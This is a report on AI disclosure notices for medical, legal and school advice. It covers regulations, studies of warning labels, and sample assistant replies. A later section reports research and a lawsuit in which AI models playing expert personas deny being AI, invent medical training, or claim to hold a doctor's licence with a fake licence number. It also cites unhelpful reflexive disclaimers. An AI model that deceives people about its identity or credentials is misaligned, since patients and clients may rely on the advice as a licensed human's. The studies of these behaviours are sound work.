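The Commission expects the public to be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility for published text that relies on the review exemption, and how to contact them. A client about to act on private advice needs this information even more. Writing "I am responsible for this advice" doesn't usually change a professional's legal duties, but it keeps the client from thinking that nobody is responsible for software errors.

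A notice shouldn't shift the professional's job to the client. "AI can make mistakes, so please check important information" is reasonable on a free chatbot, but in a lawyer's letter to a tenant, it leaves him to do work he is paying the lawyer to do.

The contact details should include the hours and who will answer. The clinic should also call the number from time to time to check that patients can reach a person and not a full voicemail box.

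### When the notice appears and how often

The European Commission expects people to get the notice no later than their first interaction with the AI, in a form that clearly stands out from the surrounding text. It recommends placing a chatbot's notice near the text box. A voice system should identify itself in words at the start, since a tone alone is not enough. In a letter or portal message, the notice is best placed at the top, because readers may decide what to do before they reach the end. California's AB 3030 requires this placement for occasional clinical messages.

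Readers divide their attention between a label and the rest of the page. In the experiment with faces, people looked at labelled pictures in more but shorter glances, without spending more time on them overall. They had only four seconds per picture, so the finding may not apply to someone reading a letter. Still, it is a reason to keep a notice short and put it near the advice it concerns.

The Commission says one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. It considers reminders likely to be needed in riskier settings, including health advice, legal assistance, financial advice and complaints, and with children, elderly people and people in distress. A 71-year-old who asks a portal assistant about dizziness is both elderly and seeking health advice. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

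The Commission doesn't set an interval for reminders. A portal could remind the patient when the conversation changes, for instance when she goes from asking about opening hours to asking about a drug, or when she comes back the next day, because she is most likely to misjudge what she is dealing with at those points.

Too many reminders can defeat their purpose. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, had 102 people install phone apps over three weeks and showed them about five permission warnings per weekday. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked to do something risky, such as delete their photos. Among people who always saw the same design, the share of risky apps refused fell from 87 to 55 percent. When the design kept changing, it fell only to 76 percent. Refusals also partly recovered after a day or more without warnings.

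Most patients get far fewer messages than that, so they should take longer to start ignoring a notice. A doctor who sees the same warning on 60 drafts a day is more like the people in the experiment. Changing the colours might help, but the Commission recommends standard labels because people recognise them more easily. A clinic could keep the same label and use it to report what the doctor checked, which differs from message to message. Vance and colleagues didn't test whether varying the content this way holds attention as well as a new design.

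People can notice a warning and still not be protected by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A fuller warning, that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly lowered their trust in it. But they remained about as convinced that they were in the right, and were no more willing to make amends.

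The first result is unsurprising if participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The second is more worrying, because people came to think less of the source but were still influenced by it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because people don't feel the risk applies to them. A notice like "I have not checked your other medicines" might work better, because it is more personal and gives the patient something to do. Their experiment didn't test such notices, though.

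Reminders could even harm people who use a chatbot because they are lonely, according to two researchers whose opinion paper is covered in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that these users already know the chatbot isn't human, and that hearing it again may make them feel more alone. This is a reason to be careful with reminders in mental health chats, but it hardly applies to a question about a deposit.

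### How much detail to give

Prajod and Cools tested both one-line notices and detailed ones that listed what the AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants checked sources for 31 percent of articles without a notice, 42 percent with a one-line notice and 46 percent with a detailed one.

Only the detailed notices lowered trust, and the drop was significant only for lifestyle articles, where trust fell from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15. Half the participants would have subscribed to an outlet that gave no notice, and 28 percent to one that gave detailed notices. This difference was significant only when the notice disclosed that AI had written most of the article. Even so, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis preferred detailed notices. Of the 11 who preferred a one-line notice, eight suggested a short notice with more information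 on request.

The experiment can't show that length alone reduced trust, because the detailed notices also revealed more AI work, such as "factual synthesis", than the one-line notices did. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the later ratings. Participants gave interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking sources.

A precise notice can help in some settings. *LLM or Human?* describes an experiment in which 69 readers with machine-learning expertise judged summaries of research papers. Some were told whether each summary was written by a human, written by AI, or written by a human and edited by AI. The rest guessed, and did no better than chance. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in the AI-edited summaries averaged 0.83 among readers who knew the source and 0.28 among those who were guessing. For summaries written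 entirely by AI, the averages were almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.51.

Readers who knew the sources chose the AI-edited summary 55 percent of the time when they compared all three versions. They commented on whether a summary gave enough evidence, while readers who had to guess the sources looked for signs of AI. But the guessers knew that AI might be involved and suspected it everywhere, so the notice settled a doubt they already had. A notice may create that doubt in patients, since most of them don't already have it.

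Findings about news readers apply only partly to professional advice. A patient can't change doctors as easily as a reader who distrusts an article can open another website, and telephoning the clinic to check a reply takes more effort than revealing a source on a screen. A patient can also act on knowing what her doctor left unchecked, while a reader can do nothing with the fact that AI helped with "content structuring". The fall in trust among news readers is therefore a poor reason to leave out what the doctor didn't check.

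The tendency to skip long notices probably does carry over. Six participants expected readers to skip the detailed ones, and some compared them to cookie banners. A clinic could keep its notice to two or three sentences and link to the name of the model and the results of the clinic's tests, but anything the patient may need to act on belongs in the notice itself.

### A weak and a better notice for each case

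The better notices below are usable only if the professional did what they describe.

| Case | Weak notice | Better notice |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's reply | At the bottom: "This message may have been created with automated tools and was reviewed by your care team." | At the top: "An AI program drafted this reply. I checked it against your medicines list and your fall last winter. If you feel faint, or if I have missed something, call our nurses on 555-0142, 8 to 5 on weekdays." |
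| The tenant's letter | In the engagement letter: "We use advanced technology, including AI, to serve you efficiently." | At the top of the advice: "An AI model drafted this letter, including the prediction that a court claim would probably fail. I then read your lease and the relevant court decisions, and I agree. I am responsible for this advice. Before you answer the landlord, you can call me on 555-0178 to discuss it, at no charge." |
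| The student's mark | On the school website: "AI tools support assessment at our school." | Beside the mark: "A marking program proposed 58 before I read your essay. I then read all of it and kept the mark. The program wrote comments 1 to 4, and I wrote comment 5. To have another teacher read the essay without seeing the mark, email the head of English by 14 March." |

In the patient's notice, "drafted" replaces "may have been created" because the clinic knows whether AI wrote the draft. "An AI program" replaces "automated tools", which could mean a spelling checker. "I" replaces "your care team" so that the patient knows who looked at the message and whom to hold responsible. A list of the specific checks replaces "reviewed", and the telephone number gives her a way to act. The notice moves to the top so that she sees it before the reassurance. The clinic should keep these details out of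 any email or text alert, where someone else might read about her fall.

The tenant's notice is now in the advice instead of the engagement letter because that is where he needs it. It no longer mentions efficiency, which was advertising. It identifies the prediction as the AI's because his decision depends on it, and ABA Opinion 512 treats such influence as a reason to consult the client. The lawyer then states what she read and whether she agrees, and accepts responsibility. She offers a call before he answers the landlord, when it can still change the outcome. The call is free because a client who pays by the hour may be reluctant to ask for one.

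The student's notice replaces a general statement about the school with facts about one essay. It gives the order of events because a teacher who has already seen a mark of 58 may be drawn towards it. The comments are numbered so the student can see which ones only the program wrote. The last sentence adds a person, a deadline and a second reading that the first mark can't influence. The notice appears beside the mark because a student disappointed by a 58 is unlikely to search the school's website for its AI policy.

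### Testing whether people understood

A clinic can confirm that its software displayed a notice without learning whether anyone understood it. Prajod and Cools told their participants to read the notices, yet six of the 40 missed or didn't read at least one. They excluded those six, which made sense for a study of how people react to notices. A clinic testing its own notice should count such cases as failures, because the notice didn't reach those patients.

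Asking people whether a notice influenced them isn't a good test either. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.12 for texts without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with one, so people evidently gave middling ratings even when there was no disclaimer.

It is better to ask the patient factual questions after they have closed the message, such as "Who wrote the first draft?", "Did anyone check it against your record?" and "What would you do if it left something out?"

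Suppose a clinic tests its notice on 50 patients and 43 of them (86 percent) correctly answer who wrote the message. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 74 to 93 percent. The clinic can reasonably conclude that most patients like these would understand who wrote the message.

The clinic can't conclude that at least 80 percent of patients would answer correctly, because the true figure could plausibly be as low as 74 percent. At that rate, about 260 of every 1,000 patients would answer incorrectly. If 172 of 200 patients had answered correctly, which is also 86 percent, the interval would run from just over 80 to about 90 percent, and the clinic could make the claim.

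The result also depends on how the clinic asked the question. If the only possible answers were "AI" and "my doctor", 86 percent correct could mean that 72 percent of patients knew the answer and half of the rest guessed it. Offering more options, including "I don't know", would reduce correct guesses. Some patients might also have answered correctly without the notice. To measure what the notice adds, the clinic should randomly give other patients the old wording or no notice and ask them the same questions.

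An average can also hide a group that understands the notice poorly. If ten of the 50 patients were over 70 and only six of them answered correctly, the interval for that group would run from 31 to 83 percent. That is too wide to show whether most patients over 70 understand the notice, but it is reason enough to test more of them before relying on the notice for a 71-year-old.

Patients may know who wrote the message without knowing what the doctor checked, so the clinic needs to score those two questions separately. It should repeat the test if it changes the wording. It could also test whether people act on the notice. Volunteers could read an invented record that includes a fall, followed by a reply in which the doctor says she has not checked the record. The clinic would count how many would call about the fall.

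### Records an outsider can check

A regulator or a client's lawyer may later ask whether a notice reached a particular person. To answer, the organisation needs records that its systems create when each message goes out, because a policy document doesn't show who received a notice.

| Record | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|
| Every version of the notice, with dates and screenshots from a phone and a computer | What people saw, and whether they could easily miss it |
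| A log of every use of AI, with the message or decision it contributed to | Which people should have received a notice |
| The message as sent, including the notice and the time | Whether this person received one, and when |
| What the professional opened, and which statement about checking she chose | Whether the notice was true |
| Each message sent without a notice under a review exemption, with the reviewer's name | Whether the exemption applied |
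| The questions and all the answers from comprehension tests | Whether the organisation knew that people misunderstood |
| Calls and complaints that followed a notice | Whether the contact details worked |

An outsider should start with the log of AI use, because a list of sent notices won't show which were missing. She could draw 50 AI-drafted replies from the log at random and look for the notice in each patient's copy. For replies sent under a review exemption, she would need the evidence of real review that an auditor would look for. The log should come from the drafting software, ideally supplied by the vendor, so that the clinic can't leave out awkward cases.

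According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), organisations that sign the code commit to a policy on human review before publication and to naming who holds editorial responsibility. Those that don't sign must be ready to show regulators how they comply by other means. Neither rule covers private advice, but a clinic, law firm or school could follow the same model by writing down what its staff must check and naming the person who answers for the notices. Records of these checks will contain health details, legal advice and marks, so the organisation should limit who can open them and decide in advance when to delete them.

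## How an AI assistant should state its role and limits

An organisation can write a notice once and check it, but an assistant composes what it says about itself during the conversation. EU law requires providers to ensure that people are told they are talking to an AI, and Utah requires businesses to disclose this when a customer clearly asks. Neither rule covers what a chatbot should tell a patient who asks where it learned medicine or assumes it has seen her record. What an assistant says in such cases depends on how the developer trained the model and on the instructions added by the clinic, law firm or school.

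### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, mostly sets out factors for them to weigh, but it is stricter about identity. As quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it tells Claude never to deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing a persona with another name.

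The word "sincerely" makes an exception for fiction. If a user asks Claude to play a ship's surgeon in a story, and another character asks the surgeon whether he is a doctor, the user isn't trying to find out what Claude is. If the 71-year-old who asks about her dizziness asked the same question, she would be. When an assistant can't tell whether the question is sincere, it should assume that it is, because interrupting a story does little harm, while a false answer could lead a patient to rely on the assistant's advice as if it came from a doctor.

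OpenAI's rules are similar. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* lists the assistant's identity among the facts that are "typically appropriate to share with the end user", even when a developer's instructions are private. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies*, a third-party summary, users can also expect products built on OpenAI's models not to deny being an AI when sincerely asked, whatever the product is called. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

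The same notes describe the Model Spec as a document about "intended" behaviour. Whether models behave as intended is a matter for testing.

### What models do when told to be an expert

An expert persona is an instruction that makes a model speak as a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer. Companies use these personas to get a suitable tone and vocabulary, but the instruction can also lead the model to make up a professional history.

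Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested 16 models with each of four expert personas, asking four questions about the model's expertise, starting with how it acquired its knowledge. For comparison, each model also answered with no role and as an ordinary AI assistant. Diep ran 50 conversations for every combination, producing 19,200 answers, and had another model judge whether each answer acknowledged being an AI.

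| Role | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No role | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

On the opening question alone, the rate was 35.4 percent for the financial adviser and 3.8 percent for the neurosurgeon. One model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Individual models averaged between 2.8 and 74.2 percent under the expert personas, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its average.

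The models were partly following instructions. Diep's instructions described the neurosurgeon as having 25 years of experience at top medical centres, but said only that the financial adviser had helped hundreds of clients. The gap between them may therefore reflect the biographies more than the professions. This doesn't help a patient, who sees the answer but not the instructions.

When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the instructions for a neurosurgeon persona, the rate at which models acknowledged being AI rose from 22.7 to 66.6 percent. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2 percent, perhaps because a model can follow that advice about medicine while staying in character about itself. The first instruction didn't work for every model, and one model's rate fell by 8 points.

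Diep tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and never asked them outright whether they were AI. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covered that question and included closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers first collected 3,152 questions from people in 49 countries who imagined being unsure whether they were talking to a human. They then asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions while the models played roles such as a bank's customer service agent.

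The text models identified themselves as AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time, and the speech models between 10 and 57 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so for 13 percent of questions and its later GPT-5.1 for 86 percent. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

Claude Opus 4.6 identified itself as an AI in close to 90 percent of cases when it had no assigned role, but in fewer than 5 percent when its instructions included "Never say you are AI." *RealityTest* also counts evasive answers as failures, so some of these failures may not have been denials. But an evasive answer could break Anthropic's rule if it deceived the person into thinking a human was replying, and a patient who had asked a plain question could easily draw that conclusion.

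Only 31 percent of participants' questions were direct. Other people asked things like "Are you married?" or requested a video call. An assistant that discloses it is an AI only when asked "Are you an AI?" will fail to tell many people who are trying to find out.

A clinic that uses an expert persona should remove any human biography from it, add Diep's sentence, and ask the assistant both direct and indirect questions under the instructions it will use in practice. Even if the assistant answers honestly in all 50 trials, its failure rate could still be nearly 6 percent, so the clinic should also keep a permanent label on the screen.

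### "Are you a doctor?"

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) separate questions about identity from questions about role. They argue that an AI must always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", because an AI can tutor.

The question "Are you a doctor?" falls between the two groups. It sounds like a question about a role, and an AI can explain symptoms, but "doctor" also implies a person with a degree and a licence whom a medical board can discipline. A patient who asks usually wants to know whether the advice comes from such a person, so "yes" would be false even if the assistant had already said it was an AI. The same applies to "Are you a lawyer?"

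### Laws against claiming a licence

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, addresses this false claim. The state already restricted who may use titles and letters that imply a healthcare licence, and AB 489 extends those restrictions to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It also forbids these companies to suggest, in advertising or in the system's output, that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The state's healthcare licensing boards enforce the law, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

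A developer could violate AB 489 just by naming a health chatbot "Dr. Anna", even before anyone uses it. The law doesn't cover chatbots that pose as lawyers or teachers.

Other states have narrower rules. Oregon bars AI from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". Nevada bars AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care.

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under an ordinary licensing law that long predates chatbots. The company is behind Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks the Commonwealth Court to "restrain the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". Hooper Lundy's *Pennsylvania Charges Character.AI with Unlicensed Practice of Medicine* calls the suit the first of its kind that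 state regulators have brought against a chatbot developer.

A state investigator opened a Character AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters, including one described as a doctor of psychiatry, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*. When the investigator mentioned feeling sad and empty, the chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. The investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, and it allegedly replied, "It's within my remit as a Doctor" (AI Law Wiki, *Pennsylvania v Character AI*). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character AI Over Fake Medical Claim* adds that a chatbot claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number.

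The state wants an order that stops this conduct immediately. No court had tested the allegations when officials announced the suit on 5 May.

AP's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) points out that the case could raise the question of whether an AI can practise medicine, as opposed to repeating what is on the internet. Who made the claim is also in question because, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026), users created the site's more than 18 million characters. AB 489 avoids the harder question of whether an AI can practise medicine, because a regulator has to show only that the words implied a licence.

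In January 2026, Character.AI's chat window displayed "This is A.I." in small type, as a screenshot in Gausen and colleagues' paper shows. The notice accurately identifies the chatbot as AI, but someone who reads it and then gets a licence number from the chatbot could easily conclude that the state has approved an AI psychiatrist.

### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

Medical disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each. They counted as a disclaimer any explicit statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, but not a suggestion to see a doctor. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from 2022 models and 0.97 percent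 of answers from 2025 models.

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached a disclaimer to 80.7 percent of its mental health answers but only 0.3 percent of its answers on drug safety and interactions. The loss of disclaimers therefore made little difference to a patient asking about a blood-pressure drug, who would hardly ever have seen one even in 2022.

Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers for medical images fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to between 26 and 69 percent of images, depending on the type, so a simple average across the four 2025 models would be about 10 percent.

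A much larger test suggests that advice to see a professional has largely replaced the disclaimer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models descriptions of 19 mental health cases, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Of the 35,055 answers, 85 percent recommended consulting a professional and 11 percent included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified. When the patient or a relative seemed to be asking, 95 percent recommended a professional and 14 percent included the disclaimer.

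| Model | Patients told to consult a professional | Patients told it isn't a doctor or isn't qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

These figures depend heavily on the method. Human coders found a recommendation to consult a professional in 74 percent of one sample, while the AI judge found one in 85 percent of the same sample. GPT-3.5 Turbo disclaimed being a professional in four-fifths of Sharma and colleagues' mental health answers but in only 12 percent of the answers that Flathers and colleagues collected for patients, so the two studies can't be combined into a single trend.

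### For and against a disclaimer on every answer

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. They argue that people may mistake a fluent, confident answer for advice a clinician has approved. Omitting the disclaimer can also suggest a relationship that doesn't exist. Someone who has described her symptoms, answered follow-up questions and received a plan has been through something much like a consultation, and may reasonably think somebody is looking after her.

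The argument against a standard disclaimer is that it carries no information if it is attached to every answer. "I am not a doctor" is as true in an answer about vitamin C as in one about chest pain, so it can't help readers tell the two apart, and they soon stop reading it. It can also replace the help they came for. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) recommends a concise disclaimer or a referral on medical, legal and financial questions. But one of its examples of a bad answer does little more than state that the assistant isn't a licensed financial adviser and can't say whether to buy a stock. Another is "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", given to someone who is thinking of suicide.

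Cautious answers can also leave out important information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked models an open-ended question about what they would recommend, 92 percent of answers to clinicians mentioned the drug, compared with 18 percent of answers to patients. Part of the gap may be because the clinicians' version of the question named the diagnosis, while the patients' version only described the symptoms. But when the question was specifically about medication, 79 percent of answers to patients included the drug, so the models could identify it from the patients' descriptions.

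The Model Spec includes a question similar to the 71-year-old's, from a user who gets dizzy when standing up. The approved answer explains that blood pressure can drop on standing, mentions medication as one cause, suggests getting up slowly, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. It leaves out "I am not a doctor," which makes it better. But it includes no questions about which medications the user takes or whether the user has fallen, and those facts would change the advice for the 71-year-old.

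### Whether warnings change what people do

A Princeton senior thesis, *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), tested warnings on a legal chatbot with more than 900 people. Participants saw a weak, medium or strong warning, a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, or neither. They then read about a legal problem and asked the chatbot for advice. The warnings, modelled on those of leading chatbots, did not significantly reduce trust or reliance. The estimated effects of stronger warnings were modest and too uncertain to count as a finding.

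If the five groups were equal, each had about 180 people. A comparison of that size would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so the thesis is good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a small one. Twenty-one percent of the participants had already asked a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of them found it credible and acted on it.

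Other experiments had similar results. Diep cites a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which people trusted a chatbot more when its style was authoritative, and telling them beforehand that it might be inaccurate did not lower their trust. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warning people about flattering chatbots did not reduce the chatbots' influence either.

All these warnings are about the chatbot's general reliability, and users may be sensible to ignore them if the answers are usually good. A specific statement that the user can act on, such as "I can't see what other drugs you take", may work better, as with written notices, but none of these experiments tested one.

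### What a useful limits statement contains

As models improve, "I may be wrong" becomes less true and less useful. Other limits remain however good the model is, because they depend on what it can see and who is responsible for it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicide, sorts such limits into types, including being unqualified, unable to be present, unable to check on the person tomorrow, and unable to summon help. It also records whether the chatbot connects a limit to a reason to seek help from someone else, which is a useful test for any statement of limits.

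| Limit | Why it matters even when the general answer is right | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| No examination | Nobody has measured her blood pressure | Have it checked |
| Missing records | A fall, a second drug or a clause in the lease may reverse the advice | Supply the fact, or ask someone who has the file |
| No professional responsible for the answer | Nobody will follow up or notice a deadline | Ask who, if anyone, will read the chat |
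| No legal privilege | The other side may be able to obtain the chat | Keep admissions for a lawyer |
| No way to act | The assistant can't send an ambulance or call back | Know which signs mean calling now |

An assistant should mention only the limits from the table that could change what the person does next. Where it can, it should ask for missing facts instead of listing them as limits. If the answers show that the general advice is unsafe for this person, the assistant should stop advising and give them a way to reach a human, either a phone number or a button that passes on the conversation.

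Telling users that "nobody owes you a duty of care" may be false when a business runs the assistant. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Lawyers can also take on duties without meaning to. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a malpractice verdict against a lawyer who had told a woman, in a single meeting, that he didn't think she had a case. A clinic's or law firm's assistant should therefore state facts such as "no lawyer has read this" and make no claim about what the business owes the user.

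The limit people are least likely to guess is that privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer from an opponent, may not cover what they tell an AI assistant. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude. A tenant who broke a door might well tell a chatbot about it as freely as he would tell his lawyer.

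### Sample replies

Suppose the 71-year-old asks a general chatbot, which has no access to her record, whether her new drug can cause dizziness.

> "Yes, dizziness when you stand up is common in the first weeks on many blood-pressure drugs, and it often passes. Get up slowly, and sit down if it starts. I can't see your medical record, so I don't know whether you've fallen in the past year or take anything else that lowers blood pressure. If either is true, call your clinic today. Don't stop the tablets before you talk to the clinic. If you faint, hit your head or have chest pain, call an ambulance."

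The reply gives the answer first so that the limits don't obscure it. It mentions only the limit that could make the advice wrong for her, which is that the assistant can't see her record. A portal assistant that can read her record should bring up the fall and the second drug itself, rather than ask her about the fall. It should also tell her that her doctor won't see the chat.

If she replies that she has fallen and does take another drug, and then asks, "Are you a doctor?", the assistant should first say no, then explain what that implies.

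> "No, I'm an AI. No doctor has read this conversation, and nobody will call you about it. What I said about getting up slowly is general advice. Because you've fallen and take a second drug, someone needs to check your blood pressure and look at both prescriptions. Please call your clinic today and tell them about the fall, even if you think they know."

The tenant asks whether he should accept half his deposit.

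> "I can't tell yet whether half is a good offer. It depends on where you live, what your lease says about deductions, and whether your landlord sent you an itemised list in time. In some places a landlord who misses that deadline loses the right to keep anything. If you give me those facts, I can explain the rules. This chat may not be confidential in a court case, so I suggest leaving out anything you would tell only a lawyer. Signing the offer could end your right to claim the rest, so I'd find that out before signing."

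If he asks, "Are you a lawyer?", he most needs to hear about representation and deadlines.

> "No, I'm an AI, and I can't represent you. No lawyer has checked what I've told you. I'm not tracking any deadlines for answering your landlord or going to court. A tenants' advice service or a lawyer can confirm those deadlines and read the offer before you sign it."

On a law firm's website, the chatbot should also tell him whether a lawyer at the firm will read the conversation, and when.

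The student whose last essay got a 58 asks an AI tutor whether the next one is good enough for a 60.

> "In your second paragraph, you say the treaty caused the war but give no evidence, so I'd fix that first. I can't predict your mark because I haven't seen your teacher's marking criteria or your earlier essays. If you paste in the criteria, we can go through them one at a time. If anything I say doesn't match what you learned in class, I'd suggest asking your teacher."

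"Are you a teacher?" allows a softer answer than the other two questions, since an AI can honestly call itself a tutor.

> "I'm an AI tutor, not a teacher. I can help you practise, but I don't decide your mark, and your teacher won't know what we worked on unless you tell them. I suggest checking your school's rules before you use any of my wording in work you hand in."

An AI tutor should also stop tutoring in some situations. If a student writes that someone at home is hurting them, the tutor should say at once that it can't alert anyone, and give the name of a person at the school and the number of a helpline that can.
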